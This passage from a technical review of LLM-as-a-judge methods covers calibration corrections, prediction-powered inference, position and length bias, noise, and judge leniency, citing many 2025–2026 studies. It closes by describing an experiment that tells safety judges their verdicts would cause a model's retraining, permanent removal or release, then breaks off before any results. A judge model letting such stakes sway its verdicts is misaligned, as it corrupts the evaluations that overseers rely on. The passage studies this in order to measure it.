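where *p* is the observed rate on *n* new outputs, TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates, and *g* and *b* are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration set. With the adjustments, the interval in this example runs from 56% to 100%. Judging a million new outputs would only narrow it to about 59% to 99%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

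The team would do better to ignore this judge. If people labelled 100 random outputs from the new batch and found that 75 deserved to pass, the interval would be about 67% to 83%. Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly, assuming verdicts are free. Under their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be at least 85% accurate, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs deserve to pass. At 95% accuracy, it helps only if the true pass rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

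They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. This case is favourable because the corrected rate is 0% and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge had passed 50% of the outputs instead of 30%, 200 labels would produce an interval about 21 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take almost 900 labels.

### Starting from the human labels

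Prediction-powered inference takes the human labels as its starting point and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's pass rate on new items − judge's pass rate on the calibration set)

In the original version, λ is 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the least variance. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels.

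For the judge in the table, λ is about 0.5. People passed 83% of the calibration set and the judge passed 92%. If the judge passes 90% of the new batch, the estimate is 83 + 0.5 × (90 − 92), or 82%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for when the judge is worth using this way. If the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is at least 0.4, adding the judge is like having about 1.5 times as many labels. The squared correlation in the table is only 0.13, so by the standard theory, adding the judge to 100 human labels would be like having about 115.

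### When the new items differ from the calibration set

The two methods gave 75% and 82% for the same batch because they make different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the new items resemble the calibration set, so it treats most of the judge's two-point drop as noise. The correction formula assumes that the judge's two accuracy rates stay the same, but it allows the share of good outputs to change. If the new batch contains more bad outputs, 75% is the better estimate. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that only the correction formula remained unbiased when the true pass rate changed.

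But a judge's accuracy rates can change too, because a new chatbot may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If the true negative rate fell from 29% to 20% and the true pass rate were 75%, the judge would pass about 92% of outputs, and the old correction would give a corrected estimate of 84%.

Fiedler found a much worse case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of accuracy rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers: the sum of its two accuracy rates, minus one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated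 the gap at 15 points.

Fiedler therefore advises teams to measure the judge separately on each model before sharing a correction, and to publish both accuracy rates with intervals. Separate calibration sets double the labelling needed to compare two models, but sharing a correction was risky even when the judge seemed about equally good on both. On maths questions where the two models were nearly tied, the shared correction again produced a clear lead for Qwen.

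### Biases that the verdicts can't reveal

A team may also want to remove one particular bias, such as a preference for the first answer or for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) explains why the judge's own verdicts are enough to estimate its preference for the first answer but not its preference for long ones.

Suppose a judge chooses answer A over answer B by 4 to 1 when A comes first, and chooses each equally often when A comes second. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, only one combination fits both results: A's quality gives it odds of 2 to 1, and coming first doubles those odds while coming second halves them. The team can separate position from quality because it can change the order without changing the answers.

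A long answer, however, is long in every comparison. If a judge prefers it to a short answer by 3 to 1, the long answer may be three times as likely to be better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may like length. If we raise the estimated preference for length and lower the estimated quality of every long answer to match, the statistical model's predictions don't change. Comparing the answers with hundreds of others doesn't help. In all 48 sets of real verdicts that Xu and colleagues checked, every possible size of length bias fitted the data equally well. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

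Software can still produce a "debiased" score, but only by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. When longer answers are better, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve. Xu and colleagues report that it helped on a benchmark of answers designed to look better than they are, but hurt on two more ordinary benchmarks. It also improved the rankings of five cheap judges in their own test, but they had built that test so that length and quality were unrelated.

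They offer two ways to get the missing information. A team can label at least ten items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. It can also write the same content in a short and a long version and measure the judge's length bias by comparing how often each version wins. The second method works only if the extra words add nothing a reader would value.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, 2025) instead ask how much more the judge favors longer answers than people do, which can be estimated from a small set of human labels. They point out that people may like some of the same features, so removing the judge's preference completely could move its verdicts further from theirs.

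### What DIAL does with limited human labels

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) applies these ideas to many judges at once. The researchers collected more than 410,000 comparisons from 21 LLM judges, with answers shown in both orders. Their method estimates each judge's position bias and removes it. It then describes the remaining preferences with one ranking that the judges broadly share and a few directions in which they differ. Finally, it uses human comparisons to find the mixture of the shared ranking and these directions that best matches people's preferences.

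This greatly reduces how much a team has to estimate from human labels. Ranking 100 items from human comparisons alone means estimating 99 numbers, but the team has to estimate only three if the judges' preferences reduce to a shared ranking and two directions of disagreement.

Using the judges saves human labels, but it introduces an error if people value something that none of those directions captures. More human labels can't correct that error while the estimate has to be a mixture of the judges' preferences. Cai and colleagues calculate when the saving outweighs the error. In the example with 100 items, if the mismatch adds 0.05 to the average prediction error (measured as log loss), using the judges helps up to roughly 960 human comparisons, after which the human comparisons do better alone. DIAL can therefore adjust how much it relies on the judges by testing how well each setting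 predicts held-out human comparisons. On three benchmarks, it made better use of small numbers of human labels than a ranking based on those labels alone.

### Items with no single right label

All these methods treat the human label as correct. A stronger version of the fourth view is that some items have no single right label, because a word such as "harmful" has several reasonable meanings.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to collect labels: forced choice, where a reviewer must pick one label, and response sets, where the reviewer marks every reasonable label. With response sets, an unclear reply can get both SAFE and UNSAFE. Forced choice doesn't record whether the reviewer was sure or had to break a tie.

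This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. In the following invented example, reviewers break ties in favour of SAFE:

| Type of reply | Number | Reviewers' forced label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 60 | SAFE | SAFE | SAFE |
| Clearly unsafe | 20 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | 10 UNSAFE, 10 SAFE |
| Either label reasonable | 20 | SAFE | UNSAFE | SAFE |

Judge A agrees with the forced labels on 80 replies and Judge B on 90, so the team would pick B. But B accepts half of the clearly unsafe replies. All of A's labels are reasonable, and it differs from the reviewers only by breaking ties the other way. With response sets, A would score 100 and B 90.

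The forced labels also distort the total, putting the share of safe replies at 80% when we can only say that it is between 60% and 80%. Correcting a judge against these labels would reproduce how the reviewers broke ties, and the narrow interval around the result would be misleading. Guerdan and colleagues make the same criticism of prediction-powered inference.

They tested the problem with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for ambiguous items. One remedy is to add a third label, such as MAYBE, and tell reviewers to use it whenever both of the others are reasonable. The team must then make a policy decision about how to treat those items. If it wants to block anything that could reasonably count as unsafe, Judge A is right on all 100 replies.

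### What is lost when a model settles the meaning

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that even when a model's choice of label is defensible, people lose the debate through which they would normally decide what a term means. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one without that debate. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT which books did.

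Three of the losses they describe matter most for LLM judges. The judge gives borderline cases a definite label, so nobody learns that the rubric needs work. The power to decide what "harmful" means moves from people who must justify their decisions to the companies that build the model. And if others reuse the labels as ground truth, one model's interpretation becomes the standard for later systems.

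Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people settle ambiguous terms too. They think models are different because models do this cheaply and at enormous scale, users often take the output as final, and there is usually no way to appeal. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often these harms occur. Their argument also applies to human labels that a team collects by forced choice and reduces to a majority vote. A team can avoid much of the loss by recording disagreement and naming someone to decide what the rubric means.

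### When people and models are hard to tell apart

The strongest evidence against giving human labels priority is in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The researchers, all doctoral students, took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. They labelled the texts independently, without discussing hard cases. Thirteen language models and 165 crowd workers used the same written instructions, known as a codebook.

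All the LLMs except one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less. People and models tended to disagree on the same texts, and clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts and rules, so a team shouldn't assume the model is wrong whenever it differs from a person.

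That assumption can matter a lot. In the table of 100 outputs, the judge passed 12 that the human failed. If the human was wrong about 5 of those, the judge's true negative rate is 42% instead of 29%, and the corrected value for an observed pass rate of 90% is 83% instead of 75%.

GPT-5.5 helped write the study's main codebooks, which may have made them easier for models to follow, although the findings held for three studies with their original codebooks. The texts came from political science, so the results may not apply to long dialogues with hidden facts. People and models may also share mistakes, even when their agreement rates match.

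Nakamura and colleagues still have people write the codebook, apply it to a small random sample and review the texts on which models disagree. For the ambiguity that remains, they calculate a range instead of a single total, much like the 60% to 80% above. This fits Han and Kim's finding that disagreement between judges shows which criteria are unclear but not what the experts meant.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts that model verdicts may replace human ratings where the stakes are low and the criterion is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health. This seems right even if models label as accurately as experts, because someone accountable has to decide which risks are acceptable.

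### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. Under this guidance, teams should run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores vary. They should also compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using measures that correct for chance. Finally, they should use a separate judge for each criterion and compare scores from at least two different models.

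The comparison with experts is the part that fits the fourth view, though a team that wants to correct its totals also needs to measure the judge's accuracy separately on good and bad outputs. Google's suggestion that consensus between models can help teams spot problems without immediate human review is less secure, because models often make the same mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Disagreement between two models is a good reason to have a person look at an item, but a team still needs to label some of the items on which the models agree.

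## How much verdicts depend on order and presentation

The four views disagree partly about facts, the first being how much a verdict depends on things that shouldn't affect it, such as the order of the answers, their length or the wording of the rubric. A team controls most of these when it builds the prompt. If better design removes the errors they cause, that supports the first view. The team has to measure and correct any errors that remain, as the fourth view recommends.

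### The swap test

In a swap test, a judge chooses the better of two replies, such as "Yes, you can take two" and "Yes, you can take two of the vitamin tablets", then chooses again with the order reversed. The verdict is consistent if the same reply wins both times. If the reply in the same position wins both times, either the order decided the verdict or the judge was guessing.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use three measures to tell these cases apart:

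- Repetition stability comes from running the same prompt several times without changing the order. It is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, averaged over all prompts.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. It is −1 if the first slot always wins, +1 if the second slot always wins, and 0 if neither has an advantage.

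With two answers, the formula for preference fairness simplifies to the share of pairs on which the second slot won twice minus the share on which the first slot won twice.

An invented example with ten pairs shows why all three are needed. Judge A has a firm opinion on two pairs and guesses on the other eight. Judge B never guesses, but it picks the second slot on four pairs where it can't tell which answer is better. Typical results would be:

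| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins in both orders | 6 pairs | 6 pairs |
| First slot wins twice | 2 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Second slot wins twice | 2 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Position consistency | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Preference fairness | 0 | +0.4 |
| Repetition stability over three runs | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Position consistency alone can't distinguish the two judges. Repeating the same prompt can, because A's guesses change between runs while B gives the same verdict every time. The swap test also makes A look more consistent than it is, because a guess has an even chance of picking the same answer in both orders, and four of A's six consistent verdicts were lucky guesses of this kind.

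### From the first demonstration to 15 judges

Wang and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) that reordering the answers could reverse a comparison between two chatbots. They proposed having people judge the items most sensitive to order. Shi and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues also found that verdicts from the two orders conflicted less often when the answers' scores were further apart.

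Shi and colleagues then tested 15 judges on more than 150,000 evaluations, using MT-Bench and a software benchmark called DevBench. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent judges on MT-Bench, choosing the same answer in both orders on 82% of pairs. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of pairs on MT-Bench and only 23% on DevBench. Its preference fairness on DevBench was +0.75, meaning that when order changed its verdict, it nearly always favored the second answer.

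The preferred slot also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost balanced on MT-Bench (+0.01) but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench (+0.22). GPT-4 was balanced on MT-Bench but leaned towards the first answer on DevBench (−0.13). A team therefore can't measure a judge's slot preference on one task and use it to correct verdicts on another.

Shi and colleagues conclude that position bias in capable judges isn't random, because most of them had a repetition stability above 0.85, and the best exceeded 0.95. I agree for the strongest effects, but chance still plays a part. GPT-4's stability on MT-Bench was 0.97 over three runs, which implies that two identical runs would disagree on about 6% of pairs. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 18% of pairs, so chance could explain about a third of its inconsistent verdicts.

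Their best-known finding is that bias grows as the answers become closer in quality. This is plausible, but their way of measuring quality may exaggerate the relationship. They estimate the quality gap between two models from the judge's own verdicts and count every inconsistent pair as a tie. Ties pull a model's win rate towards 50%, which they read as a small gap. If a judge is consistent on only 40% of pairs, the win rate must lie between 30% and 70%, however different the answers are.

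The audit of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues includes a check that avoids this circularity, because the labels on JudgeBench come from known answers. JudgeBench pairs are hard to tell apart by style, and the median share of verdicts that changed with order was 17%, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. But order affected two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Order seems to matter most when the judge can't work out which answer is better, and judges can differ in which pairs they find hard.

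### How much of a flip is noise

A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations may alter the output, even at temperature 0. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0, with the model version fixed. Two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts on 0.13% to 9.7% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

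For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts. The changes were concentrated in a minority of items, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Most of this noise averaged out over the benchmark, and Gemini ranked the same models in the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, two runs produced a different top three or top five about half the time.

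Noise also depends on the setup. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts in Ayyagari's main study, but 2.9% in an earlier pilot with a different prompt and free-text answers. Stored responses from earlier calls may have lowered Ayyagari's figures. A team therefore needs to measure noise on its own prompts before comparing it with the effect of swapping the order of the answers.

Norman and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison but don't make it themselves. The table shows how often verdicts changed when the order was swapped, and how often they would change if the judge simply ran again. The second figure is one minus the audit's repeatability score.

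| Judge | MT-Bench, swapped | MT-Bench, rerun | JudgeBench, swapped | JudgeBench, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 2.1% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 18.1% | 11.2% | 15.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 1.2% | 21.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 look equally sensitive to order on MT-Bench when the answers are swapped, but more than half of Minimax's verdict changes would probably have happened without the swap, compared with almost none of Qwen's. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, swapping the answers changed hardly any verdicts beyond those expected from noise.

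These rough estimates treat the repeatability score as plain agreement between runs, which fits the audit's other consistency figures. Norman and colleagues call it a chance-corrected coefficient. If it is, the noise would be about half as large, but order would still account for less than two percentage points of the changes in Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on MT-Bench.

Subtracting the noise can also hide a slight preference for one position. Suppose a judge picks an answer 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Two runs in the same order disagree 48% of the time, and two runs in opposite orders disagree 52% of the time. In general, the difference between these two rates is the square of the change in probability, so a shift of 20 points adds only 4 points of disagreement. Preference fairness would be −0.2, which is much easier to notice, so a team should look at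 both measures.

Yang and colleagues report flip rates without a matching baseline for noise. On a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers, reversing the order changed 32.0% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, their smallest judge, and 14.7% from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Across their eight judges, more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts (correlation −0.957). The 14.7% is a reason not to trust a single order, but some of it must be noise, and we can't tell how much. M2.7 was the latest of the MiniMax models and had the highest rate among them; the lowest was 11.7%.

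### Steady preferences for one slot

Norman and colleagues highlighted two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. They measured position bias as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and 50%, and reported 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini.

Those two figures are probably too high. If a judge always picks one of two answers, its position bias can be at most half the share of verdicts that change with order, or about 0.095 for Qwen. Nine of the 17 judges with both measures exceed this limit, most likely because MT-Bench allows ties. A tie lowers the first slot's share of wins without showing a preference for the second. The flip rates in the table are more reliable, and they still show that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent when a comparison is repeated in the same order, yet change nearly a fifth of its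 verdicts when the order is swapped.

A much stronger preference appears in a test by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*. They asked three judges to compare summaries of the same source text in both orders. The table covers only pairs on which the judge's choice changed with the order, leaving out ties:

| Judge | Pairs affected | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice | Other pattern |
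|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in 794 of the 795 cases where it picked the same slot twice. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model that separates each judge's slot preference from the quality of the answers. They estimate that Haiku would favour the second of two equally good summaries by about 110 to 1. The corresponding odds are about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek, whose preference could be zero.

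In the 21-judge audit, the same Haiku model changed only 12.3% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the order of the answers changed. One possible reason for the gap is the prompt. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to output only a single letter, so the judges couldn't compare the summaries in writing first. Villuri and colleagues found that forcing small models to answer with their first token made them much more dependent on order, although those models favoured the first slot. The tasks also differed, so the two results don't prove that the prompt caused the gap. But they do show that a judge's position bias depends on its setup, so a figure from someone else's benchmark may be badly wrong for a team's own.

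### Length and wording

Judges may also prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict, and found that it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias is now small, at least with their prompt.

The correlations with length are oddly low. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02. Longer answers are also sometimes better, and surface form alone predicts many of the human votes on MT-Bench, so we might expect a judge that agreed with people to show some correlation with length. The calculation may have combined both answer orders in a way that cancelled the effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that judges ignore length.

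Padding an answer without changing its content is a better test of length bias because it holds quality fixed. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with the same harmless, generic text, their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Padding still affected the stronger judges, but much less. These answers came from an adversarial benchmark, so the effect might be smaller for ordinary answers.

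Shi and colleagues found that position bias has little to do with length. The length of the question, the answers and the whole prompt barely helped to predict how consistent a judge was when the answers were reordered. The average length of the answers helped slightly to predict which position a judge favoured.

When a judge labels one reply at a time, the order of replies can't sway it, but the wording of its instructions still can. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, and asked for a verdict of SAFE or UNSAFE. They reworded the policy and had three people check that each new version meant the same as the original. To measure noise, they also ran the original prompt three times at temperature 0.

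| Judge | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Extra changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no effect from rewording beyond its own noise. Without the noise baseline, rewording would seem to change 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but most of those changes were noise. Gemini 3 Flash was the least stable judge, and it also often returned unreadable output after the rewording. If those failures count as changed verdicts, its changes beyond noise rise to 26.6 points.

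For most of the affected judges, the most damaging edit moved the policy's exceptions from the rules they qualified into a section at the front. This edit raised the share of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts that changed by 9.1 percentage points. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and all but one of those changes were from UNSAFE to SAFE. The judges' verdicts therefore depended on the policy's content, although the smaller judges' verdicts also depended on its layout.

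Weng and colleagues still rate GPT-5.6 Sol as "fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts involved clear cases and rewordings with the same meaning. This seems too harsh. A judge that changes 6.3% of its verdicts on a rerun would change some clear cases whatever the wording, and they didn't subtract this noise from the 31%. The test used only 200 items for this judge and didn't reorder any answers, but it is good evidence that a strong judge can apply a safety policy consistently when someone rephrases it.

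Adding irrelevant version numbers and review notes to the policy also affected the verdicts, changing 2.5% to 10.5% of them, mostly from SAFE to UNSAFE. The 10.5% was for GPT-5.4-mini. Noise could account for more than half of that figure, but it shouldn't favour one direction so heavily. A team can easily avoid this error by leaving such material out.

### What each remedy removes and costs

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. Each answer then appears once in each position, so a consistent preference for one position no longer favours either model in the totals. This doubles the number of calls. Choosing the order at random gives much the same protection on average without extra calls, though any single verdict may still depend on the order.

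Some teams don't vary the order of the answers at all. In Ayyagari's main study, the baseline model's answer always came first. The usual way of loading RewardBench for judges that compare answers puts every preferred response first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order to get meaningful results from the benchmark.

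Swapping the order gives the judge no new information. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, and averaging the two orders would leave most of those pairs without a winner. That is more accurate than naming a winner that depends on the order, but a team would do better to change the prompt or the judge. Adding more judges isn't a safe substitute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges with different position biases cancel each other out, but all three of their judges favoured the second slot, so in a fixed order their biases would have added up.

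After judging in both orders, a team can count every disagreement as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. This stops order from deciding the winner, but it mixes pairs of equal quality with pairs the judge couldn't handle. It also doesn't remove lucky guesses, such as the four in the ten-pair example. Ties become more common as the number of answers grows. When Shi and colleagues asked judges to pick the best of three answers and rotated the order, GPT-4o chose the same winner every time on 68% of sets, down from 76% with two answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 70% to 34%.

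Wang and colleagues propose having people decide the order-sensitive items, which keeps information that calling a tie would discard. This takes less human work as judges improve. By the audit's MT-Bench figures, people would need to read about 38 pairs in 1,000 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 189 with Qwen 3 8B. But most of the 38 pairs for Opus would be flagged because of noise, and rerunning the judge in the same order would have flagged about as many.

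Scoring each answer separately avoids order effects, but single scores are often too noisy to separate good answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI judges scored pairs of strong responses to 29 tasks, 50 times each, at temperature 1. Scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale, while the average gap between two responses was only 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A team would need about 63 scores per response, or 126 calls per pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 at the 5% significance level.

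Ayyagari's results at temperature 0 also suggest that separate scoring is noisy. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 scored MT-Bench answers one at a time, the result of comparing two models' scores (a win for either model or a tie) changed between runs on 12% and 15% of first-turn comparisons, respectively. When the same judges compared answers directly on Arena-Hard, 5% and 4% of verdicts changed. The benchmarks differ, so this isn't a clean test, but it gives no reason to think separate scoring avoids the problem. Separate scoring also doesn't remove the effects of length or wording.

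Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces noise. Yagubyan found that a single comparison matched the majority verdict of 50 runs about 87% of the time. Reaching 90% took 3 runs on average and reaching 95% took 11, but on the harder half of the tasks, reaching 90% took 15. Lowering the temperature to 0 requires no extra runs, and it cut the average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so these figures reflect both chance and order effects. If a team always uses the same order, repetition will only make a preference for one position look more certain.

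The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to be fair, but the evidence for it is poor. Zhang and colleagues told the judges to be impartial, and Haiku still chose the second slot almost every time its verdict depended on order. Yagubyan compared a prompt that asked for "an impartial judge" with one that asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of 20 cases, and the second prompt generally gave less consistent results. Neither study tested a prompt without this kind of instruction, so it may help a little, but teams shouldn't rely on it in place of a swap test.

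Choosing a stronger judge seems to help more than any of these. In the audit, the best two judges showed almost no order effect beyond noise, even with their built-in reasoning switched off or reduced. A model's family is a poor guide to how much order affects it. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the judges most affected, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias of all 21. The first view therefore looks largely right for comparisons, since a team with a strong judge, a random order and temperature 0 can probably keep order effects small. The effect of length is less certain, because the largest study may not have measured it properly.

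### What would settle the question

The main uncertainty is whether strong judges remain this steady on pairs they find difficult. A team could test this on about 500 close pairs with trusted labels, judging each pair five times in each order, which takes 5,000 calls per judge. The test should use the same prompt and reasoning settings the team uses in practice, since both may affect the result. If verdicts from opposite orders disagree no more often than verdicts from the same order, and neither position wins more often than the other, randomizing the order is enough.

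If order still matters, the team should check whether judging once in each order gives more correct verdicts than judging twice in the same order. To test the effect of length, it should pad a copy of one answer in each pair and measure how much more often the winner changes than when the original pair is rerun. The trusted labels are essential throughout, because a judge that prefers the same wrong answer in both orders would pass every swap test.

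## Whether judges pass outputs that should fail

A team can detect position bias by swapping the answers, but needs trusted labels to detect leniency. How often judges pass bad outputs is the second factual question that divides the four views. It matters most to the second view, which relies on the judge to identify doubtful verdicts.

### How the mix of outputs hides leniency

Suppose a judge passes 96% of good outputs and rejects only 25% of bad ones. The table shows how it would do on four batches with different shares of bad outputs:

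| Bad outputs in the batch | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of passing everything | Judge's pass rate | Bad outputs among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 95% | 95% | 4% |
| 10% | 89% | 90% | 94% | 8% |
| 20% | 82% | 80% | 92% | 16% |
| 40% | 68% | 60% | 88% | 34% |

The judge's true negative rate is 25% in every row, but the error in its pass rate changes from batch to batch. In the first batch, the pass rate is almost exactly right because the judge wrongly rejects 38 good outputs out of 1,000 and wrongly passes about 38 bad ones, so the errors cancel. In the last batch, the same judge passes 88% of outputs when only 60% deserve to pass. A team that tests its judge on a good chatbot and then uses it on a worse one, or on prompts designed to cause failures, could make this mistake without any warning.

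A strict judge can also look accurate when most of the outputs in a batch are failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on recordings of AI agents using computers. On a hard subset in which 70% of the runs had failed, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, about as often as a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been.

### Fourteen judges of feedback on student code

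The 96% and 25% figures come from *Beyond Consensus*, by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025). They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had every model judge each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Invalid feedback gave a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

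Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

The prompt may have caused some of this leniency. It contained one worked example, and the only verdict visible in the published version is "valid". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested how such examples affect judges that assess answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in the prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on the other, 29.5 and 19.5 points more than people did. With an equal skew towards rejection, the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate. The paper tested only one set of examples skewed towards acceptance, so something else about those examples may have contributed.

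Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a minority veto, rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. After the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts, the veto estimated each model's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. But it caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were accurate mainly because it wrongly passed about 5% of all feedback and wrongly rejected about 4%, so the errors nearly cancelled. Choosing four as the threshold also required human labels.

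The second remedy, regression, estimates every judge's two accuracy rates and every model's true share of valid feedback together. It finds the values that best fit the 196 pass rates (14 judges times 14 models) while staying close to the human labels where those exist. Without labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for five models, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

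The paper describes this as a small amount of labelled data, but labelling five models' feedback took about 200 hours of work. The 1.2-point error is also less impressive than it looks, because five of the six models had nearly the same share of valid feedback. Guessing, without a judge, that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points. The method also assumes that a judge is equally accurate on every model's output, which was far from true in Fiedler's biology test.

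Both remedies improve totals, which supports the fourth view, but neither finds many of the bad items. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback.

### Telling the judge what depends on its verdict

Leniency can also vary with information unrelated to the item. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, and had three open-weight judges label each one SAFE or UNSAFE. Each judge labeled every response under four different prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the others gave one consequence: low scores would lead to the model's retraining, low scores would lead to its permanent removal, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

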